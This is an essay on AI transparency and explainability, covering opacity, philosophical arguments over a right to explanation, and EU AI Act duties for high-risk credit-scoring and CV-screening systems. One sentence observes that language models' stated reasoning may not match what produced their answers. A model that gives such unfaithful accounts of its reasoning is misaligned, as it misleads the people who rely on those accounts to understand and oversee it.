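# Transparency and explainability of AI: the ethical case, the EU AI Act and company practice

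## What it means for an AI system to be opaque or explained

Ethicists, regulators and companies demand that artificial intelligence (AI) systems be transparent and explainable. A system is transparent when information is available about its purpose, data, design, performance, limits and use. It is explainable when a person can get understandable reasons for a particular output. Both demands respond to opacity. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The European Union has written versions of both demands into law, chiefly in its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which it amended in July 2026.

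Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of €8,000, a computer model scores her application, and the bank refuses. She wants to know whether the bank has its facts right and what she could change before applying again. The clerk who has to tell her wants to know whether to trust the score in her case or ask for a second look. The engineer who maintains the model wants to know whether it predicts well for sound reasons or relies on an accident of the old data, such as a form that branch staff filled in only for customers already in arrears. The banking supervisor wants to know whether, across all its loans, the bank is misjudging risk or unlawfully turning away some groups, and whether anyone at the bank would notice.

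One answer will rarely serve all four. "Your debts are high for your income" may be enough for the applicant, but the engineer can't use it. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite guidance from the world's insurance supervisors that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than customers do. They also note that the Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, objected as early as 2001 to "black box" models that a bank's own staff did not understand well.

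### Written rules and trained models

A bank could decide loan applications with a written rule that refuses anyone whose repayments would take more than 35 percent of net income or who missed a payment in the past year. Somebody chose each criterion and can be asked to defend it. The clerk can point to the criterion that a refused applicant failed.

To build a trained model, engineers instead collect records of past loans, each with the borrower's details and whether the borrower repaid. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model's predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody therefore writes down the criterion for refusing a loan. The Act makes this feature central to its definition of an AI system, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how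 to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

Some trained models are still easy to follow. Logistic regression, a statistical method that long predates the present wave of AI, estimates the probability of default as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ.

The x's are the applicant's details and the b's are the parameters. With six inputs, a person can do the sum by hand and see how much each missed payment changes the score. This method, logistic regression, is so simple that when Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) wrote about it in *AI's impact on banking*, a newsletter of the European Central Bank (ECB), it was not yet clear whether it counted as AI under the Act.

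The same newsletter describes workshops with 13 European banks, where the AI models for credit scoring were mainly based on decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and a single tree is as readable as a written rule. Banks combine many trees to gain accuracy. In gradient boosting, a common way to combine them, the algorithm builds trees one after another, fits each to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their results. A model of 500 trees with four levels of questions each holds up to 7,500 questions and 8,000 end values, and an applicant's score is the sum of 500 of those values, one from each tree. The applicant's income may appear in hundreds of the questions, with a different threshold each time and after different earlier answers.

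The engineer can print the whole model exactly, but nobody could read the printout as a reason for refusing the applicant. An income threshold of €2,137 is there because it divided past borrowers slightly better than €2,100 did, not because a lender considered that figure significant. Training rewards accurate prediction, whether or not the parameters match ideas a lender would recognise, such as an overstretched household. A pattern can also predict default well without being a fair ground for turning someone down. Neural networks are even harder to read this way, because their parameters are weights on the connections between simple computing units, not questions about an applicant. The largest networks have many billions of these weights.

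### Burrell's three sources of opacity

The form of the model is only one reason why people cannot follow a decision. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), often the starting point for later work on opacity, gives three reasons: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and form of learned models.

A system can be opaque because its owner chooses to keep it secret. A credit bureau, for example, may withhold even a simple scoring formula to protect a trade secret or to prevent applicants from gaming it. Disclosing the formula removes this kind of opacity. If publication would do real damage, an independent auditor can inspect the formula and keep it confidential.

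An AI system can be opaque because the reader lacks the technical knowledge to understand it. If the bank published the code of its scoring system, a programmer might work through it in an afternoon, while the refused applicant would learn nothing. More disclosure of the same kind would not help her. Technical education would help, though slowly, and so would journalists and others trained to read such material on the public's behalf.

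The last source of opacity is the mismatch between a calculation over many dimensions and the way people reason, which remains even when the code is open and the reader is an expert. Burrell illustrated this with a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits. A person tells a 3 from an 8 by looking for loops and strokes, but the network's internal units did not correspond to these parts. The remaining options are to use a simpler model, to keep learned models out of decisions where reasons matter, or to build separate tools that summarise how the model behaves.

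The refused applicant usually faces all three obstacles at once, but the differences between them matter. A bank may blame the complexity of its model when it simply does not want to publish, and a legislator may order disclosure when the obstacle is complexity. The European Commission's public *AI Act* page justifies the law partly on the ground that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect. This is true of the 500 trees in the sense that no short reason can be read off them. But if the model is a secret six-line formula, the bank could find the reason in a minute, even though the applicant could not.

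### Transparent, interpretable, explainable, faithful

The words that people use for the remedies overlap in ordinary speech, and the loan shows why they need separating.

Suppose the bank publicly discloses that its scoring system is a boosted-tree model trained on ten years of the bank's own loans, states its error rate, and warns that it performs poorly for people new to the country. The system is now fairly transparent, but the applicant still doesn't know why it scored her low.

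An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it works. Examples include a short rule list and the six-input regression above. An interpretable model is not necessarily transparent, because a bank can use a readable rule list without showing it to anyone. Interpretability also depends on a model's size as well as its type, because a rule list with four thousand entries is as impossible for a reader to follow as a neural network.

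Even a complex model can be explainable. The bank can keep its 500 trees and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that a separate method produces after the model has been trained. Feature attribution methods, of which SHAP is the best known, give each input a share of the output. The clerk's screen might then show that existing debt contributed most to the refusal, followed by short employment. A counterfactual explanation instead states a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the loan with €150 less in monthly repayments elsewhere can act on this without knowing how the model works.

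Whether she should rely on the explanation depends on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what drove the output. A letter that gives her short credit history as the reason is easy to understand. But if the decision rested mainly on her postcode, the letter is wrong, and she may spend two years building a credit history to no effect. The printout of all 500 trees is entirely faithful but no use to her. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that existing techniques for explaining complex models can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. Language models raise the same difficulty. They can write out steps or reasons for an answer (their stated reasoning), but even a fluent account may not match the process that produced the answer.

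Official bodies define explainability differently, as a comparison by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues shows. US regulators define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which an engineer could explain. For the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, it means that the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Ethics codes often use another term, explicability, for a principle that combines intelligibility with accountability.

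The disagreement has practical effects. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the slides that accompany the newsletter, six banks rated their credit-scoring systems fully explainable, three rated theirs partially explainable, and none chose "not explainable". These ratings are weak evidence against the Commission's worry, because the banks were describing themselves to their supervisor, the ECB cautions against generalising from so small a sample, and it found no common understanding among them of what explainability means in practice. Some could name the risk factors behind a score but could not give the detailed decision process. The slides also report that banks often automate small retail loans, and that at some of them the "human in the loop" only explains the decision to customers who ask.

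### The AI Act's roles and risk classes

The AI Act assigns duties to people and organisations according to their role in a system's life. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells the scoring model to the bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both, and most of the banks in the workshops had developed their credit models in-house. The refused applicant is the affected person, meaning the person about whom a decision is made with the help of an AI system. The Act uses the term "affected person" but does not include it in the definitions in Article 3.

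The EU AI Act's duties vary in strictness, mostly according to what a system is for. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest level now covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are lawful but subject to strict rules. Limited-risk systems carry disclosure duties, and all other systems are largely free of obligations under the Act.

The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways a system can become high-risk. The first is to be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that needs third-party assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The second is to be used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as employment decisions or credit scoring. Annex III systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. The loan model falls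 under point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2026). Banks expect most of their fraud-detection systems not to be classed as high-risk, even though these often use similar techniques.

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from this scheme. These models, such as large language models, can perform many different tasks, and other firms can build them into many different systems. The Act regulates them by capability because their makers cannot foresee every use. None of the banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI to score loans, but a bank might well use a chatbot built on such a model to answer the applicant's questions afterwards.

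### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendment

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had only the risk levels. The chapter on general-purpose models came in during negotiations with the Council and the Parliament, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. Before the main group of high-risk duties could begin, the legislators changed the schedule through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

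| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosures under Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated output, for generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
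| High-risk systems under Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I, such as safety components of lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Generators that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had no extra time and had to mark their output from the start. Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, is not among the postponed parts of the Act, so its starting date must be considered separately.

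In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators explained the delay by saying that technical standards and guidance had come late and that member states had been slow to set up the national authorities that are to supervise the rules. They thought keeping the August 2026 date would have raised companies' costs without justification. Another recital still lists a lack of transparency among the risks inherent to AI systems, along with bias and unpredictable behaviour.

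For the refused applicant, the delay may last beyond the dates in the table. Under the amended Article 111 (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database), a high-risk system already in use when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that is using its scoring model before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design has no such deadline.

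## The arguments over whether AI needs its own duty to explain

Doctors, judges and loan officers have always made decisions that other people could not fully follow. The idea that AI needs its own duty to explain comes largely from ethicists who wrote general principles for the technology in the late 2010s, and philosophers have disputed it ever since.

### Explicability as a fifth principle

AI4People was a European initiative that began in February 2018, with a scientific committee of 12 experts led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The committee's report, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), compared six existing sets of AI principles, including the Montreal Declaration and a proposed code from a committee of Britain's House of Lords. The six sets contained 47 principles in total. Most fitted under four headings that medical ethicists already used: beneficence (doing good),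 non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (people's right to decide for themselves) and justice (a fair distribution of benefits and burdens).

All six sets also included a demand missing from the medical framework, that people be able to understand AI decision-making and hold someone to account for it. The drafters had called this transparency, accountability, intelligibility or interpretability. Floridi and colleagues joined these into one principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). A bank could meet one half without the other. It might document its scoring model thoroughly but blame the software firm for every mistake, or name a manager who takes full responsibility for a model that nobody at the bank understands.

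Their case for a fifth principle started from a difference between medicine and AI. In a hospital, it is usually clear who is the doctor and who is the patient. With AI, a small number of people design systems that change everyone else's lives, and the workings of those systems are often "invisible or unintelligible to all but (at best) the most expert observers". They therefore proposed explicability to make the other four principles usable. To tell whether a system does good or harm, somebody has to understand what it is doing. A person deciding whether to hand a decision to AI needs to know how the AI would act. Finding out who is responsible for an unjust outcome requires some understanding of why it happened.

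This gives explicability a supporting role, and later critics have used that to argue against it. If people value explanation only as a means to welfare, autonomy and justice, they might achieve those ends without it.

The principle moved quickly into EU policy. The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), an account by the group's coordinator. The group published a draft that December and its final, voluntary guidelines on 8 April 2019, less than five months after the AI4People report. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They kept explicability but no longer listed beneficence as a separate principle. The group also turned the principles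 into practical requirements, including transparency. In a passage that the EU research project PANELFIT quotes, the group tied this requirement to explicability and applied it to "the data, the system and the business models".

By then, most AI ethics codes included transparency. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found it in 73 of 84 documents from governments, companies, professional bodies and others, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness came next, with 68. No principle appeared in all 84.

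The figure of 73 shows that transparency was a popular theme among the people writing codes, but not that they agreed on a duty to explain or that such a duty is right. It covers "communication" and "disclosure" as well as explainability, interpretability and explicability, so a company that promised to tell customers how it used their data counted alongside one that promised reasons for each decision. The drafters disagreed about what to disclose, with proposals including source code, the limits of a system, the name of whoever was responsible and the money invested. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Companies wrote 19 of the documents, more than any other type of issuer, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

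### Duties to give reasons before machine learning

Floridi and colleagues called the unintelligibility of AI only "seemingly novel", and they were comparing their list of principles with those of medical ethics. The principle of explicability looks much less new when compared with law.

British judges have given two justifications for requiring public bodies to state reasons, according to a standard legal textbook cited in Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Reasons help others predict the body's future decisions, and they tell a person who has lost whether there are grounds for appeal. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that most developed legal systems have allowed appeals on fact and law since at least the nineteenth century, and that nobody can appeal sensibly without knowing the basis of the decision.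 In the United States, an agency proposing a new rule generally has to publish the need for it, its legal authority and its reasons, and then invite public comment.

Private firms have had such duties too. A British employer must give its reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks for them. Since the 1970s, US credit law has required lenders to tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The refusal triggers the duty, so an American lender that turned down the woman who wanted €8,000 would have had to give her those reasons whether it had relied on a loan officer, a points table or 500 decision trees.

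The demand that a computer justify its output is older than today's trained models. Medical expert systems were programs that applied rules taken from specialists. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) cites the computer scientist William Swartout, who wanted such a system to show why its actions were "reasonable in terms of principles of the domain". A good explanation would connect the program's advice to what doctors knew about causes and treatment.

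The duty to explain decisions is not new, but AI poses a partly new obstacle to it. Older duties assumed that someone at the institution had reasons to give, and with a trained model there may be none. Those duties also had large gaps. American employers, for example, do not have to explain each rejection to the applicant. They have to justify a hiring practice if its results look discriminatory, and the regulator's rule of thumb is that no protected group's hiring rate should fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. A new law could reasonably fill such gaps, although they also exist for human decisions.

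### What people need from institutions they cannot avoid

Vredenburgh gives the fullest argument that people have a moral right to explanation. The argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that a right limits what decision-makers may do. On this view, anyone defending a right must show that a weighty and widespread interest is under threat, that the proposed limit would protect that interest better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the resulting burden.

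Vredenburgh calls this interest informed self-advocacy. It consists of people's ability to tell decision-makers what matters to them while the rules can still be changed, to plan how to meet the rules, and to challenge a decision that misapplied the rules or applied an unfair one. Someone who spends three years getting the qualifications for a job is planning in this way. The refused loan applicant needs both to plan and to challenge.

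Some decisions, such as a café's choice to stop serving soup, need no explanation. Vredenburgh argues that the interest in an explanation becomes weighty in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, such as the criminal courts, the welfare office, or the institutions that distribute credit and work. The people at the top have power over those below but know little about their circumstances. Those below cannot leave, so they need some other protection against error and arbitrary treatment. It is a familiar idea that a state may punish only people who had the chance to learn the law and obey it. Vredenburgh extends this idea to other institutions that shape people's prospects.

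Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of wrongdoing is not enough. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them, although he was qualified. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had already been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal employment regulator. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. They could have the same evidence and not realise that it mattered, because they would not know what the employer thought the test measured or whether it measured that well. An explanation would have to include the employer's reasons for using the test.

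Vredenburgh asks for something more modest than a trace of the model's calculations. Institutions should describe the rule in general terms and give their reasons for it. People should also be told what tends to cause the outcome that the rule rewards (what helps borrowers to repay, for instance) and have free access to experts who can help them use this information. A general description proved useful in Australia, where the government used an algorithm to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year, which produced false debts for seasonal workers who had earned nothing for months. Once campaigners had made the method public, people could contest their debts without seeing the details of their own calculation.

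But that algorithm had a simple rule to publish. For a model with thousands of branching questions, a short general rule may be only roughly true, and an institution could even use it to make people falsely believe they understand. Vredenburgh's answer depends on the stakes. If an institution imposes serious harms or withholds something people are entitled to, it should not use a procedure so opaque that they cannot learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided the explanation leaves everyone equally well placed. Vredenburgh also assumes that computer scientists can already produce useful explanations of complex models cheaply, and the argument about cost depends quite heavily on this factual assumption.

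Other philosophers reject the right itself. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming paper, distinguishes several meanings of the phrase and concludes that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, including an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision.

Even if Vredenburgh's argument succeeds, it supports a duty on powerful institutions to explain their decisions, whatever they use to make them. It does not give AI a special status, as Vredenburgh acknowledges: "Algorithms just make the stakes more vivid." The paper opens with the example of Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* whom a court of human officials arrests and executes without ever telling him the charge.

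### Scale, uniformity and nobody to ask

Justifying a separate duty for AI requires showing why automated decisions need explanation more than human ones do. The most obvious possible reason is scale. A loan officer who distrusts people with short employment histories may turn away a few dozen of them in a year, while a model with the same fault applies it to every customer of the bank on the same day.

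This problem is worse when several banks buy the same model. Loan officers differ, so an applicant whom one of them treats badly can try another branch or bank, but a shared model will make the same mistake about her at every bank that uses it. Vredenburgh argues that if a government required banks to use several different scoring models, it would matter less whether any one of them came with a personal explanation.

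Automation may also leave people with nobody to ask for an explanation. When Indiana automated decisions about welfare, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate". Previously they would have phoned a caseworker and learned which paper was missing or which line they had forgotten to sign. "Now they don't have anyone to call," a state senator said, in an account that Vredenburgh quotes. The philosopher Seth Lazar has a related worry about political power. According to a summary by MINT, a research group he leads, those who govern must do so in a way that the public can know about and challenge, and opaque computer systems may make that impossible.

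Zerilli and colleagues doubt that any of this is unique to AI, and argue that the standard of transparency should depend on how much is at stake. Human decisions can also have enormous reach, as when a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country or a head of government sends an army to war. Zerilli and colleagues also reject the argument that machines need closer scrutiny because nobody can punish them. Fines and dismissals exist because people have motives that lead them astray, and a machine has no such motives to correct.

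They are right about reach, although the consequences are less comfortable for companies than they may appear. Supreme courts hear both sides in public and publish long reasons. By the same standard, a bank whose model decides for a million customers owes much more explanation than a branch clerk does. The reply about punishment is weaker, because penalties can still influence the bank, which does have motives. The people in Indiana had lost somebody who could listen, notice the missing signature and put the matter right. An agency could restore that by hiring caseworkers and giving them authority to change decisions, without making the software easier to understand. The argument from the missing person therefore supports human contact and review more than it supports explainable models.

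### Whether AI is more opaque than people

This dispute involves three claims that are easy to confuse: that AI is more opaque than people are, that it is opaque in a different way, and that its opacity can be remedied while ours cannot. Each claim needs its own support and would justify a different duty.

Zerilli and colleagues dispute the claim about degree. People can nearly always give reasons for what they did, but those reasons may have little to do with what moved them. The paper quotes a researcher on lending who believes that much depends on the first few seconds and on how much the decision-maker likes the applicant, so a well-groomed young person has a better chance of a loan than an unshaven one. A loan officer would not give that reason in a letter. A review of psychological research found that prejudicial publicity affected judges and jurors in similar ways, even when they were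 doing their best to be impartial. A judge who has already settled on a fair result may also search for a precedent that supports it. Appeals do not always remedy these problems, because appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, and the losing side often needs permission to appeal.

Zerilli and colleagues apply this argument to AI using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. One can describe matter and forces, describe how the parts of a mechanism work together, or take what Dennett called the intentional stance and describe beliefs, desires and reasons. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason is a good explanation, and a map of her neurons would not improve it. Nobody requires judges to supply such a map for their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues think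 that people should likewise expect an algorithm's decisions to be explained by reasons, and that demands to inspect its internal workings hold it to a double standard.

They still support a legal right to an explanation, and they recommend four styles that other researchers had collected, using a car insurer as the example. The insurer can tell a driver which factors counted for and against her, how people like her were classified, what happened in a similar past case, or what she would have to change. For instance, she might have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10 percent of her driving had been at night. In the terms of the loan example, the first style is a feature attribution and the last is a counterfactual explanation.

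Opponents of a separate duty worry that requiring AI to explain more than people do could cause harm. The House of Lords committee on AI said in 2018 that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation, even if this meant delaying some uses of neural networks. If a delayed system would have made fewer mistakes than the officials it was meant to replace, people would keep suffering the officials' mistakes because the system failed a standard that the officials don't meet either.

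The argument that human decisions are opaque too is a strong reply to anyone who thinks they are transparent. It does not show that people and AI are equally opaque, and no general argument could. A loan officer is certainly harder to inspect than a regression with six inputs, and perhaps easier to question than a network with billions of parameters. A proper comparison would measure how well the officer's stated reasons predict the officer's decisions, and how well a model's explanations predict the model's decisions.

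### Whether it is opaque in a different way

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, but denies that we should therefore hold both to the same standard. People's hidden mental processes evolved slowly, in similar surroundings, and are much the same from person to person. We tolerate not seeing them because we have long experience of the behaviour they produce. Opaque AI systems, by contrast, change quickly, learn from very different data and serve very different goals.

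Hill's most dramatic example is the fear, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a powerful AI system might carry out its instructions in a catastrophic way that no human would consider. Discrimination is a more everyday example. People discriminate in ways that are by now fairly predictable, so investigators know where to look, but a model's discrimination may take new forms and be hidden in new ways. The bank's engineer faces a harmless version of the same problem with the form that staff filled in only for customers in arrears. No loan officer would have treated the existence of a form as a sign of bad character, so nobody would have thought to check whether the model did.

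Hill sees no double standard, because people and AI are both judged on how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are, and AI currently does worse. Newly arrived beings who looked human but thought in unfamiliar ways would have to meet the same demands as AI. These are factual claims, but Hill argues for them from evolution and the variety of AI systems, and offers no data on whether lending models make stranger or more harmful errors than human lenders. Even if they do, unfamiliar errors show up in tests across thousands of cases, so Hill's argument supports auditing models more than explaining each decision to the applicant.

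Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, bring the difference down to a single picture. They imagine a neural network that looks at 1,200 pixel values, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, and says whether the picture contains a dog. Inside the network, the pixels combine into more abstract features, and a decisive one might be

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅.

The network may be very accurate, yet no ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this expression. Dennett allowed explanations in terms of beliefs only where they help to predict what a system will do, and here they don't. Even if changing the second pixel to blue would have turned "no dog" into "dog" for this picture, this may be useless for the next one. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such systems proper black boxes and argue that the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommend is not available for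 them. An approximate version might be available, but nobody could check that it was faithful.

The example fits images better than loans, because a pixel means nothing by itself, while everyone involved in a loan understands "existing debt" and "missed payments", even if the model combines them in ways no one would think of. Whether an AI system is opaque in this further sense therefore depends a good deal on its inputs.

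### Whether engineers can remedy it

Zerilli and colleagues remarked that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that AI had more potential for transparency than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh took up that argument. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. Software that automatically adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor failed and signalled the wrong angle, the software pushed the nose down. Investigators needed an explanation of the design, which would show that the designers had let a single faulty sensor have such an effect. Engineers could then change the design. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it is a hopeless explanation, because it leaves out this flaw in the design.

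People sometimes need explanations of this type as well. If a man shouts obscenities because of a neurological disorder, the explanation is the disorder rather than any intention. But brain science can seldom explain an ordinary decision this way, and nobody can redesign a judge's brain. Software is easier to inspect and much easier to alter. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that because developers control how their software turns out, they are more responsible for it than anyone is for another adult's mind. They conclude that algorithms should be held to a higher standard by default, though other considerations can override this, such as the loss of a powerful but opaque tool that could bring a breakthrough. They also mention in passing that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive scrutiny.

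This argument comes closest of any in the debate to justifying a duty specific to AI, because it holds even if people are more opaque than AI. The paper's two arguments are in some tension, though. The aircraft software followed rules that engineers had written, so the fault could be traced to those rules. A trained network has no such rules, and if it is truly a black box, reading its design will not reveal the reason for a refusal.

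A bank that builds a lending model decides which records to train it on, which inputs to allow and how complex it may be. The bank can choose a model that people can read, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges for high-stakes decisions. It can also run the same application through the model a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which no one could do with a loan officer. Testing is needed to establish whether a readable model would be less accurate and whether the repeated runs yield a faithful explanation.

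### Whether explanation is the right thing to ask for

The remaining critics mostly set aside the comparison with people and ask what purpose an explanation serves. London answers with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they treat bipolar disorder with lithium although its mechanism is still uncertain. They could do so responsibly because they had evidence that the drugs helped. London argues that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, explaining how a result comes about can matter less than producing it reliably and verifying its accuracy. On this view, a hospital should require evidence from careful trials that a diagnostic system works, as it does for a drug.

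In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply to London by also appealing to the good of patients. A diagnosis helps only if a doctor and a patient act on it, and how well they act depends on how they understand it. A slightly less accurate system that doctors can interpret may therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they misread or refuse to use. This prediction about behaviour would need to be tested.

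London's argument is also weaker outside medicine. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so it cannot check its refusals in the same way. Even an accurate prediction may also rest on grounds that a refused applicant could fairly object to, such as where she lives, and patients rarely have that kind of objection to a drug.

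Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that a decision needs an explanation if it could do serious harm, whether a person or a machine makes it. A bank employee who refuses someone a loan should therefore give a reason, but nobody needs an explanation of how software sorts photographs by colour. On this view, a principle that applied to all AI and only to AI would burden harmless uses and exempt human decision-makers. The older credit laws fit this view well, since they apply to refusals by people and machines alike. The AI Act fits it in part. Its strict duties depend on what a system is for, as Robbins would want, but they cover only decisions in which an AI system plays a part.

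The catch in Robbins's title is a more ambitious argument. Robbins claims that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. If an applicant was refused because of their postcode, for example, the reader of the explanation has to know whether postcodes may count. But anyone who knows all the acceptable considerations could write them down as rules and use ordinary software instead of AI, so a duty of explicability would make AI pointless. Buijsman, in a survey of philosophical work on the need for explanation, presents this as a Catch-22.

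The dilemma does not hold in every case. A lender may know that debt, income and missed payments are proper grounds for a decision without knowing how much weight each should have, or how they interact. A model can learn the weights in training, and an explanation can still reveal that it has also used a postcode. Robbins's argument is stronger for tasks such as recognising a tumour or a dog in an image, where nobody could list the acceptable considerations in terms of pixels.

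In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as preventing discrimination or making sure that a decision is justified. In Krishnan's view, people who treat the lack of interpretability as the problem mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook others. If the worry is that a bank turns away too many applicants from some ethnic group, the bank or its supervisor can compare refusal rates, examine the training data and correct the model without understanding its inner workings. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* similarly recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, as a way to secure the benefits that people hoped to get from explanations.

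For aims that concern groups, testing outcomes can work better than explaining individual decisions. Comparing refusal rates, for example, tests for discrimination more directly than reading explanations one at a time. But explanations can also help individuals. An audit may find that a bank's errors are rare and evenly spread, yet a woman refused a loan of €8,000 may be one of those errors because someone left a digit out of her salary. She is well placed to notice the mistake if the bank tells her what information it relied on. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that even a fair and reliable system can undermine people's control over their lives if it hides how they could affect the result. The woman also wants to know how to get a different result, and on this account she could not learn that from any test of outcomes.

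Anyone who defends a duty to explain must still answer Krishnan's challenge by naming the duty's aim and showing that explanations serve it better than the alternatives do. Philosophers can say what explanations would have to achieve to be worth requiring. Only tests of the methods, and of the people who receive the explanations, can show whether the explanations that banks can produce achieve it.

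## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, most of the information about a high-risk system passes between companies and authorities. The provider keeps a technical file for the authorities and writes instructions for the deployer. The deployer must tell people that it is using such a system. Article 86 covers explaining a decision to the person it concerns.

Suppose a software firm sells a CV-screening tool to a supermarket chain that has received 3,000 applications for 40 warehouse jobs. The tool reads each CV, gives it a score from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants. A recruiter opens only the top 300. A man with eleven years of warehouse experience scores 41, misses the top 300 and gets a standard rejection email. The software firm is the provider, the chain is the deployer and the man is the affected person.

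The tool falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Point 4(a) covers recruitment systems, including those intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". This wording comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. The duties described here apply to such tools from 2 December 2027.

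### How a system escapes the high-risk class

To use the exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, a provider can't simply assert that the risk is low. Under Article 6(3), the system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common layout.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's completed notes.
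- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating CVs.

None of this helps the software firm, because its system profiles applicants by giving each a suitability score, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well they will perform at work.

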